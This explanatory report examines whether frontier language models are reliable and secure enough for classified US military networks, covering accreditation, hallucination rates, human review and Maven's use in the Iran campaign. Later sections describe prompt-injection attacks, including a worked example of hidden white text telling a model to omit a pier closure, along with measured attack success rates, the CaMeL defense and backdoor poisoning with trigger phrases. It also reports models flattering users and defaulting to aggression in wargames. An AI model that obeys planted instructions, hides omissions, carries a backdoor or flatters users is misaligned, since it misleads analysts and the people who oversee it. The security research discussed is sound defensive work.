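# Are frontier language models reliable and secure enough for classified military use?

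## Where do frontier models run on classified networks, and what does accreditation check?

A frontier language model is a general AI model that reads and writes text and is among the most capable of its time. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are built on such models. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without its maker's limits.

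Since 2025, the US military has put commercial frontier models on the networks that carry its secret and top-secret information. Critics say that the models give false answers, that an adversary can steer them and that a spy could steal them. Defenders reply that people review the output and that an air gap, the separation of a network from the internet and less trusted networks, keeps attackers out. They also cite accreditation, the official approval of a computer system as secure enough to handle data of a given sensitivity. The accreditation rules are extensive, but they were developed for ordinary cloud computing and cover less than the term suggests.

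### The agreements of May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on classified networks. The companies are SpaceX (which now includes xAI, the maker of Grok), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, describes the work only broadly: the models will "streamline data synthesis, elevate situational understanding, and augment warfighter decision-making". That could include both condensing a day's reports for a staff officer and ranking targets.

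A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight firms had contracts that day and others were still settling details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The department gave no start date or prices. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a July 6 letter to Secretary Pete Hegseth that Reflection had not yet released a model to the public.

Before these agreements, Anthropic's Claude already ran on classified networks inside Maven, Palantir's military data platform. US Central Command used it there during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Anthropic and the department then disagreed over limits on use, and the dispute went to court. By September, officials were preparing to move all classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according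 to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

GenAI.mil, the department's general AI portal, opened in December 2025 for unclassified work. Defense Mirror's *U.S. War Department Launches Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy* places it at Impact Level 5 "and above" on the department's scale of data sensitivity. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini there on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The only figures in the May announcement come from GenAI.mil, which had 1.3 million users and tens of millions of prompts in five months. These figures measure use of an unclassified tool, not how often a model is right on classified material.

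### Who controls which part

A deployment usually involves four parties. A model maker trains the model, a cloud company runs it on its servers, a platform company writes the software that selects documents, passes them to the model and displays the reply, and a military user works with that software. Palantir, for example, was an early adopter of OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds, so an analyst could depend on all three companies while seeing only Palantir's software. A bad answer may result from an error by the model or from the platform fetching the wrong document.

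OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (February 28, 2026) says the company deploys its models only through the cloud, never on devices in the field. OpenAI runs and updates its own safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden uses. Engineers with security clearances help the government on site, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. The contract permits use for "all lawful purposes" but rules out deliberate surveillance of Americans. It also forbids the model to direct autonomous weapons on its own where law or policy requires human control. A March 2 update added that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

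Nearly all of these terms restrict what people may do with the model. A fluent but false summary of an intercepted message would not breach any of them. The one passage on reliability cites Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, which requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. An analyst's question-and-answer tool is not such a system. OpenAI's account is also its own summary of the contract, with selected clauses, and Warren asked in July whether the February wording still applied under the May agreement.

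### Accreditation, step by step

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's network infrastructure, sets the rules for cloud services. Its main document, the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), sorts data into impact levels.

| Level | Data | Usual connection |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public and low-sensitivity unclassified information | Internet |
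| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which law or policy requires agencies to safeguard | NIPRNet, the military's unclassified network |
| IL5 | Unclassified information that needs more protection, including national security systems | NIPRNet |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | SIPRNet, the Secret network |

IL7 is missing from the table because DISA's published cloud guide has no such level, although the department's May announcement refers to it. The guide excludes missions above Secret, and Top Secret systems go through authorization under other policies. Breaking Defense calls IL7 "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems.

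IL6 formally requires an air gap. The cloud must be a closed environment on dedicated machines, connected only to SIPRNet, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, which draws on an earlier edition of the guide. An outsider therefore has no direct route in from the internet. Microsoft staffs its IL6 cloud with cleared US citizens. The isolation is still only partial, because SIPRNet serves many military units, other federal agencies and contractors, and new documents and model versions must be brought in from outside.

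Authorization takes two steps. The first covers the cloud service and starts when a defense organization sponsors it. An independent assessor then checks the service against a list of security requirements called controls, such as rules about who may log in. For IL6, the list starts with the "High" baseline of FedRAMP, the federal programme for vetting cloud services, and adds controls for national security systems and classified data. The assessor's report includes control test results, a penetration test (a staged attack on the system) and raw scan output, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What Are the DoD Cloud Computing Security Assessment Requirements?*. DISA staff review the report and write up the overall risk, and DISA's authorizing official signs a provisional authorization. If the data centre is off military premises, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency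 must also clear the site.

Even after a cloud service has a provisional authorization, a military programme needs a separate authority to operate for the system it builds or buys on top of that service. The programme's own authorizing official reads the assessment documents and weighs the risk to the mission before signing it. The system inherits the controls that the cloud company already maintains, which avoids much repeated work.

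Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, is an example of the first step. It received FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 approvals in September 2024, and DISA authorized it for IL6 in early February 2025, according to Phillips (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*. Also in early 2025, it received authorization for Microsoft's Top Secret cloud under Intelligence Community Directive 503, the intelligence agencies' rule for approving systems. Phillips does not specify any model versions. This is normal for cloud software, but the models in the service change under the same service name, and the February 2025 approval could not have been based on tests of models that did not yet exist.

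### What the assessors look at

Many of the detailed requirements are standard computer security. Under DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), the military owner of a system must scan for known vulnerabilities, encrypt stored data with keys the Defense Department controls, and require users to sign in with government smart cards. Administrators must be US citizens, nationals or other "U.S. persons". Firewalls and intrusion detection systems monitor the traffic.

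These measures protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. Integrity here means only that nobody has improperly altered the information. A model that invents a date while summarizing a report leaves every stored file intact, so the system can meet the integrity requirement and still give its user false information. As DISA describes them, neither of the two authorization steps includes scoring a model's answers against known facts or testing for prompt injection, in which text hidden in a document makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. A penetration tester could try prompt injection, and an authorizing official worried about a particular mission could insist on both tests, but the procedure leaves those decisions to them.

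The best public evidence on how reliable that judgement is comes from an older audit of other software. The DoD inspector general's *Audit of the DoD’s Compliance with Security Requirements* (2023) examined five Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps systems at IL4 and IL5, running on three commercial cloud services. All three cloud services held the right authorizations, but none of the five authorizing officials had reviewed all the required documents. They believed that the FedRAMP and DISA reviews had already dealt with the risk. The Army's official did not know that authorizing officials had to consider the cloud service's risks, and the Marine Corps' official had never requested the documents.

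The audit covered only five systems, not chosen at random, so it cannot show how common the problem is, though the auditors thought it might be systemic. The Army promised a full review by April 30, 2023. The Navy agreed to improve its document reviews but disputed the need for a separate re-evaluation of one system. The Air Force agreed to revise its guidance by September 30 but did not say whether it would re-examine its two systems, and the inspector general listed that recommendation as unresolved. None of these systems was classified, and officials at IL6 may be more careful. Still, the audit shows that the second official can end up trusting the first official's review instead of doing a separate one. That is a serious weakness for a language model, because only the second review considers what the system is for.

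### Who tests the models themselves?

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to adopt AI models faster. The January 9 strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) calls for the latest models to reach users "within 30 days of public release" and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. It lists the authority to operate and "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to remove. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly may waive any requirement that is not statutory. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said these hurdles are "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

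The board can waive testing rules that the department made for itself, but not the AI duties that Congress wrote into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* notes that these duties include cybersecurity frameworks, cross-functional assessment teams and test environments known as sandboxes. The existence of the waiver power does not prove that anyone has used it for a model.

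Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the match between a model's behaviour and what people intend. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank, says in *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) that slow accreditation is among the choke points that have kept AI from spreading through the military, and it regards faster accreditation as the decisive part of the US plan. Reliability is another argument for speed, because commercial models improve within months and a two-year certification would leave intelligence officers with a weaker model than the public can use.

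The 30-day target leaves little room for a fresh evaluation unless the department has one ready to run. Test results for one version of a model may not hold for the next, and a useful military test needs classified documents with known answers and people cleared to grade the results. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the department approved ChatGPT for unclassified work only "after months of security testing". That was a first approval of a new product, and an update should take less time.

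The department has good reasons to buy from several suppliers, but doing so adds to the evaluation work. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, told CNBC in May that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". The move away from Anthropic partly supports his view, since a military with no second supplier could not have planned it. But each additional model needs its own evaluation for each task, or commanders will choose among models without knowing which is more accurate.

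President Trump's policy of June 2026 gives testing more weight than the January strategy does. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" under its "assurance" pillar, and defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". The NSA's director, acting for the secretary of war, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard testing methods. The memorandum provides for publishing these methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them. A plan for computing facilities was to include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, the memorandum also replaced a 2024 one and dropped its layered review before deployment.

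The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This may conflict with the OpenAI agreement, since OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards and updates its own classifiers. The government may approve each update, but then somebody has to check how the update affects the model's answers.

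In the July letter, Warren asked what internal testing the department performs to compare the accuracy of different companies' models for a given use, and how it validates AI-generated targeting information. Warren requested answers by July 20, unclassified where possible. Neither the strategy memorandum nor the May announcement gives accuracy figures. The strategy orders measurements, but mainly of deployment speed, usage and "mission impact". Its closest equivalent to an accuracy test is a benchmark for "model objectivity", which Hegseth ties to ideological tuning rather than to factual error in general.

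Civilian testing can fill part of the gap. In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, announced a programme that grades models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But the department has begun to deploy what Vincent calls "military-tuned" versions of frontier models. Further training can change how a model answers, so a model's public score may not apply to the version on the classified network.

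## How often are the models wrong, and does human review catch the errors?

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Published hallucination rates range from under 2 percent to over 80 percent, depending on the model, the question and whether the model has the right document to work from. Whether human review is enough depends on the task, the number of outputs to review and what the reviewer can check them against, so it cannot be judged from a single error rate.

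### Why models guess

A language model is first trained to imitate the patterns in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the text were true.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate when sorting true statements from false ones. In the sorting test, half the statements are true, and the probability the model gives each one is used to judge whether it is true. Models sort well when facts follow a pattern, as in spelling, but badly when they don't, as with birthdays. The bound also includes two correction terms, which are small when false alternatives far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear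 there only once, the pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The name of a foreign brigade's deputy commander is likewise a rare fact that follows no pattern.

Developers then train the model further, and at this stage they could teach it to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage that. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero.

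*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A correct answer earns one point, so a model with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average by answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. An error loses one point at t = 0.5 and nine points at t = 0.9. An officer collecting ideas for an exercise might accept a low threshold, but one checking coordinates would want a very high one. In a talk with the same title, a co-author said that further training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

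### What the benchmarks measured

Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the Pentagon's pace of adoption, write that frontier models hallucinate on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. The range comes from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which tested 13 models from 2024. Software generated 5,000 questions, such as who played flute on "Living in the Material World", from Wikipedia pages spread evenly from obscure topics to well-known ones. The models had no search tool, and the hallucination rate counts only the questions they tried to answer.

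The table shows four of the 13. Its last column applies the one-point penalty to the HalluLens results.

| Model | Declined to answer | Wrong when it answered | Right, out of all questions | Points per 100 questions if an error costs one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 32% | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 53% | 9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 56% | 19% | −5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 85% | 13% | −61 |

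GPT-4o gave the most right answers, but Llama 3.1 405B scores higher when wrong answers are penalized, because it declined to answer more than half the questions. Neither model was told about a penalty, so the column shows only how much the ranking depends on the scoring.

The 85 percent figure is for Qwen2.5 7B, a small model that was not frontier even in 2024. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a 94 percent rate of inventing facts about things that do not exist. That figure is for Mistral 7B, another small model, in a test using made-up species and medicines. In the same test, the rate was 11 percent for Llama 3.1 405B and 66 percent for GPT-4o.

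These figures are too old to use as estimates for the models now on classified networks. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports significantly fewer hallucinations from GPT-5, which is itself more than a year old. The spread in error rates between models on identical questions probably persists, which matters to a department that buys from several suppliers.

### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

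Military users mostly ask about documents that no commercial model saw in training. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a trusted collection and adds the best-matching passages to the prompt, and the model writes its reply from them. The Air Force's chatbot NIPRGPT worked this way. According to Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*, Capt. Jonathan Nicholson called it a successful baseline in a 2025 paper, but wanted to delay wide deployment until research had solved problems of cost, data and security.

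Models make far fewer errors when they work from a supplied text. Bang and colleagues report that, on a leaderboard that tests summaries of news articles, hallucination rates in December 2024 were 1.5 percent for GPT-4o, 3.9 percent for Llama 3.1 405B and 4.6 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tasks differ too much to compare these rates directly with the 45 percent figure, but summarizing a report is closer to daily staff work than answering quiz questions from memory.

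The search can still miss the right passage, and a model that learned to guess may then guess, which is why Kalai and colleagues say that retrieval is no panacea. A model can also miscount or misread the text it is given. Messy sources make these errors more likely. Bang and colleagues describe FaithEval, a test whose passages lack the answer, contradict one another or contradict common knowledge. When the answer was missing, chat models often gave a confident wrong answer instead of admitting uncertainty. Intelligence reporting is full of gaps and contradictions, so models probably make more errors on it than they did on news summaries.

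Finally, the document itself may be wrong or out of date. A model that repeats it faithfully has not hallucinated under the HalluLens definition, and no hallucination benchmark would count the answer as a failure.

### Military tests

For a 2025 Air University thesis, Andrew Keith had ChatGPT and DeepSeek classify the political objectives of states in past wars. ChatGPT matched a human research team in 60 percent of cases and DeepSeek in 53 percent, according to Air University. Keith concluded that decision-makers cannot blindly trust such models for high-level strategic analysis. But the task calls for judgement, and two teams of historians would also disagree on some cases, so the disagreement rate is not the error rate. Newer models may also do better.

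The Air Force has run larger tests, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which companies build planning tools and military crews try them. The second, in summer 2025, asked for ways to strike given targets with given aircraft and weapons. The software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the software's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Maj. Gen. Robert Claude gave the example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon on a cloudy day. An officer has to know the weapon to notice that mistake. Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software's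 accuracy as "on par with human performance". The two accounts can both be true because the human plans also had errors.

In the third sprint that autumn, the best tool's plans were 97 percent "viable and tactically valid", against 48 percent for people, who took around 19 minutes. The organizers saw no hallucinations, according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. This is the best public result for military AI planning, and it comes with several qualifications:

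- The 97 percent belongs to the best of several tools, whose developers had cleaned and reformatted all the briefing data by hand.
- The organizers deliberately put the crews under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training.
- The data were unclassified stand-ins for the real thing, and Col. John Ohlund, who led the project, told Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that none of the tools was ready for operational use.
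- People simulated the weather by hand, because the simulation could not fully include it. The score therefore does not show that developers had fixed the earlier problem with clouds.

The sprints also provide little evidence about frontier language models. Ohlund warned that language models may not know military jargon, which suggests that some teams used them, but the Air Force did not identify the companies or describe what each tool ran on. A planning program that combines a language model with conventional optimization software could score 97 percent for reasons that do not apply to a chatbot. Later experiments have produced more information about speed than about accuracy. After one in May 2026, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that decisions had sped up significantly and that analysis of the data was continuing (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization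 in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes workload measurements from the latest sprint but gives no error rates.

Wargames test a model's judgement about when to use force. *Large Language Models and Defense Strategy* (Hou and Lax, 2026), a literature review from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, concludes that models may default to aggressive or biased outputs when a situation is ambiguous. How far such results apply outside a game depends heavily on the prompt. The history podcast Harvest of Mars quotes one study's instructions to the models, which included the line "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction", so a model that launches first after reading them may simply be following instructions.

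### Anthropic's warning and the Pentagon's reply

On February 26, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the supplier Anthropic, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that frontier systems, including Anthropic's own, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability research and that the department had not accepted. He also listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's existing uses and did not object to either.

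An Anthropic official said the company did not think the military could safely rely on its models in combat, according to Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*. The article also reports that the Pentagon itself had deep reservations about hallucination. The robotics researcher Missy Cummings has argued that language models are "inherently unreliable" and should not be used where lives are at stake, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). She told the agency that using them there would kill noncombatants.

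The Pentagon's response was mostly about who decides how the military uses AI. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* that law and policy already barred the uses Anthropic feared and that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". In a later court filing, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the department said it did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

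Michael also says in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* that the permitted degree of autonomy should depend on the risk. In his example, the United States has 90 seconds to stop a hypersonic missile, a human operator might be unable to pick out the target by eye, and an automatic shot in space would endanger few people. This is a reasonable point about the harm a mistake could do, but he gives no evidence of how often the software would make one. Outside such emergencies, the Pentagon's position depends on the person who reviews the output.

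### What happened in Iran

The 2026 campaign against Iran was the first large test of that position in combat. Kane and Chaudhry write that Claude, running inside Maven, helped Central Command generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets in that time. The Decoder, citing the *Washington Post*, says the system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them. Some accounts may have confused the number of targets suggested with the number struck.

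It is also unclear how much of this work the language model did. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists six basic functions of Maven and separates generative AI from target management and from computer vision, the software that detects objects in images. Maven also combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications into one picture, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Combining those sources doesn't require a language model. *New York Times* sources quoted by Futurism gave the narrowest description of Claude's job, saying it worked with Maven to "identify points of interest" for intelligence officers.

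Which model the department used is also less clear than it first seemed. In a sworn statement, its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited xAI's Grok with a role in striking 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*. The statement was part of an effort to block a lawsuit against xAI's data centres, so its drafters had a reason to stress Grok's importance.

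The campaign's worst known mistake was a missile strike on a primary school in Minab that killed more than 150 people, many of them children. A hallucination was probably not the cause. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault and pointed to outdated targeting data, according to a *Washington Post* report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, Futurism reports. An analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the people planning the strike missed the note and the relevant systems did not exchange data, according to The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and others familiar with the campaign who said that people were responsible.

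The case therefore provides little evidence about Claude's accuracy, but it does provide evidence about human review. RTÉ reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. In Minab, human decisions did not prevent the strike. Defenders of AI can fairly reply that software connecting those databases might have brought the analyst's note to someone's attention, but a language model working from the old record would have repeated the mistake.

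### How many errors get past a reviewer

The number of errors left after review is N × e × (1 − c), where N is the number of outputs, e is the share that are wrong and c is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch. With 1,000 outputs, a 5 percent error rate and reviewers who catch 80 percent of errors, 50 outputs are wrong and reviewers miss 10 of them. These numbers are illustrative because the public record doesn't include the error rate or the catch rate for Maven.

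By this formula, more errors can get past review even when the model improves. If the error rate halves while the number of outputs grows tenfold, five times as many errors get through at the same catch rate. The catch rate would probably also fall, because reviewers would have less time for each output.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds across the whole operation. Each target could have received more time than that, because many people work in parallel and planners can prepare targets long before a war. Tech Brew says that AI cut the team for this work from 2,000 analysts in 2003 to about 20. That figure is loose and deserves caution, but if it were right, and each of the 20 worked an eight-hour shift, they would have had under ten minutes of one person's time per target. Crews in the third Air Force sprint needed 19 minutes to produce plans, and about half of those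 plans were not viable. Checking a plan is easier than writing one, but people under that kind of time pressure are unlikely to catch every subtle flaw.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, further reduces the share of errors that reviewers catch. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Over-reliance appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public rather than trained officers, and they were not reading a chatbot's prose, so the size of the effect may differ in a headquarters. Still, the pattern suggests a short introductory course could leave staff in the group most prone to over-reliance.

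The Air Force sprints are a small example of the same process. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who began the third one as a sceptic, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust in the system. She treated them as a starting point, which is sensible when there is time to finish them. People can also distrust AI too much. In an older test, according to The War Zone, a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help, convinced that it was dangerous.

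Language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, Pete Walker, a cognitive scientist and retired Navy commander, told Defense One. Older decision aids mostly lacked this problem. An analyst who already suspects that a building is a barracks may get a well-written argument that it is one, and the human review then confirms what the analyst already believed.

Review works best when the reviewer has time, knows the subject and can consult a source that does not share the model's error. An intelligence officer who checks a summary against the original cable, with the cited passage marked, should catch most fabricated claims. But if a model identifies the wrong building because of an error in a database, an officer who can check only that database will miss the mistake. Reviewers therefore need a separate check on targets, such as recent imagery or a second analyst who has not seen the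 first answer. They also need to learn which mistakes a model tends to make, which is harder if a new version arrives within 30 days of every public release.

Commanders can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting known errors among real outputs and counting how many the reviewers flag. When commanders have only 90 seconds to decide, as in Michael's missile example, there is little review to measure, so the use of the software has to be justified by tests done beforehand.

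## Can an adversary steer a model through what it reads or was trained on?

The errors discussed so far were accidents, but an adversary can also cause errors on purpose. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document the model reads. In data poisoning, the attacker plants material in the training data to change how the model behaves later. Public tests show that both can work, although the evidence on frontier models is much stronger for prompt injection. An air gap makes both attacks harder but does not prevent them.

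### Why a document can give a model instructions

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. For example, a database can receive a command through one channel and a user's entries through another, so it never runs an entry as a command. A language model instead receives the maker's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of every retrieved document as one sequence, and it computes each word of its reply from the whole sequence.

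Developers mark where a document begins and train the model to put the user's request ahead of instructions in the document. The trained model strongly tends to do this, but no software rule enforces it, and attackers can look for wording that the training did not cover. Developers also cannot train a model to ignore every instruction in a document, because analysts need it to follow some of them, such as a note to use the corrected figures in an annex.

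Suppose a foreign port authority publishes a 40-page maintenance bulletin, with a notice on page 31 that a pier will close for repairs in March. Someone has added a line of white text on the white page instructing AI models to leave out the closure. A collection system copies the bulletin onto a classified network with thousands of other public documents. When an analyst asks for a summary, the platform extracts all the text, including the hidden line, and the model summarizes the rest of the bulletin accurately but omits the closure.

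The summary and the bulletin both look normal to the analyst. Checking each claim against its source catches most invented facts, but it doesn't reveal the omission because every claim is true. The analyst would have to read all 40 pages to notice it.

### How often the attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a three-week competition in which 464 people attacked 13 frontier models. The models worked as agents, meaning they could take actions such as editing files or handling email. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took a harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, which resembles the port bulletin, a marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

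About 3.2 percent of the 272,000 attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. More capable models were not reliably safer, since the correlation between capability and resistance was weak and not statistically significant.

These rates could overstate or understate how often a real attack on a military system would succeed. Participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A foreign intelligence service usually would not have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the rates could also be too low, because the average includes clumsy attempts by beginners and an intelligence service would use its best people.

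*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier competition, gives an average success rate of 27.1 percent for instructions planted in outside material, against 5.7 percent for instructions typed directly to the model. The 27.1 percent is not comparable with the later rates, so it does not show that models have improved a great deal. It must use a different denominator, because the competition had about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4 percent, which is close to the 2026 figure. The 2026 competition also required attacks to stay hidden in most scenarios, which makes the comparison harder still.

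Replaying old attacks gives a better sign of progress. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had previously succeeded and found that 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The difference may be partly because participants had developed some of those attacks against the older model and none against the newer one.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack with a 1 percent chance of success, tried 100 times, has about a 63 percent chance of working at least once. The table compares this formula with results for Claude Opus 4.5 on the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark of strong attacks, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

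| Attempts | Measured success | Formula, using the one-attempt rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula's figure is too high because the attempts are not independent. A model may resist every attempt in one scenario and fail quickly in another, so repeating an attack helps less than the average success rate suggests. Still, an attack with a small chance of success on one attempt had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within 100.

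The results also depend on what the model is doing. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that none of 200 attacks succeeded in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 percent without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. A department that approves a model for one task therefore knows little about how well it resists attacks in another.

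Newer models resist prompt injection better. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. But *FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses. None of these tests used a classified system, and accreditation does not require testing on one.

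### Limiting what a document can trigger

Dziemian and colleagues found that one family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They conclude that developers need to restrict what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text, because training models to resist attacks is not enough.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides a task between two models and ordinary software. One model sees only the user's request and writes the steps as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents and returns pieces of information, such as a date or a name. The software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks steps that break a security rule. Hidden text in the documents cannot add a step, because the model that writes the program never reads it.

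This protection makes the system less useful. Someone has to write the security rules, and strict rules block legitimate work or interrupt users with requests for approval. The design is also suited to tasks that can be planned in advance, but an intelligence analyst often reads one cable to decide which to open next.

CaMeL would not protect the summary of the port bulletin either. The second model still reads the white letters and can leave out the pier, because a misleading summary breaks no rule about actions. CaMeL therefore protects files and messages better than it protects an analyst from being misled. A platform can remove text that is invisible to a human reader, but an attacker can also put instructions in visible text. A second summary from a different model may reveal an omission, but only if the attack does not work on both models.

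### Poisoned training data

Prompt injection affects a model while it reads the attacker's text. Poisoning the training data can leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because their training sets are so big.

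Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor changes little with the size of the model. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A model that learned this harmless backdoor would write gibberish after seeing the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

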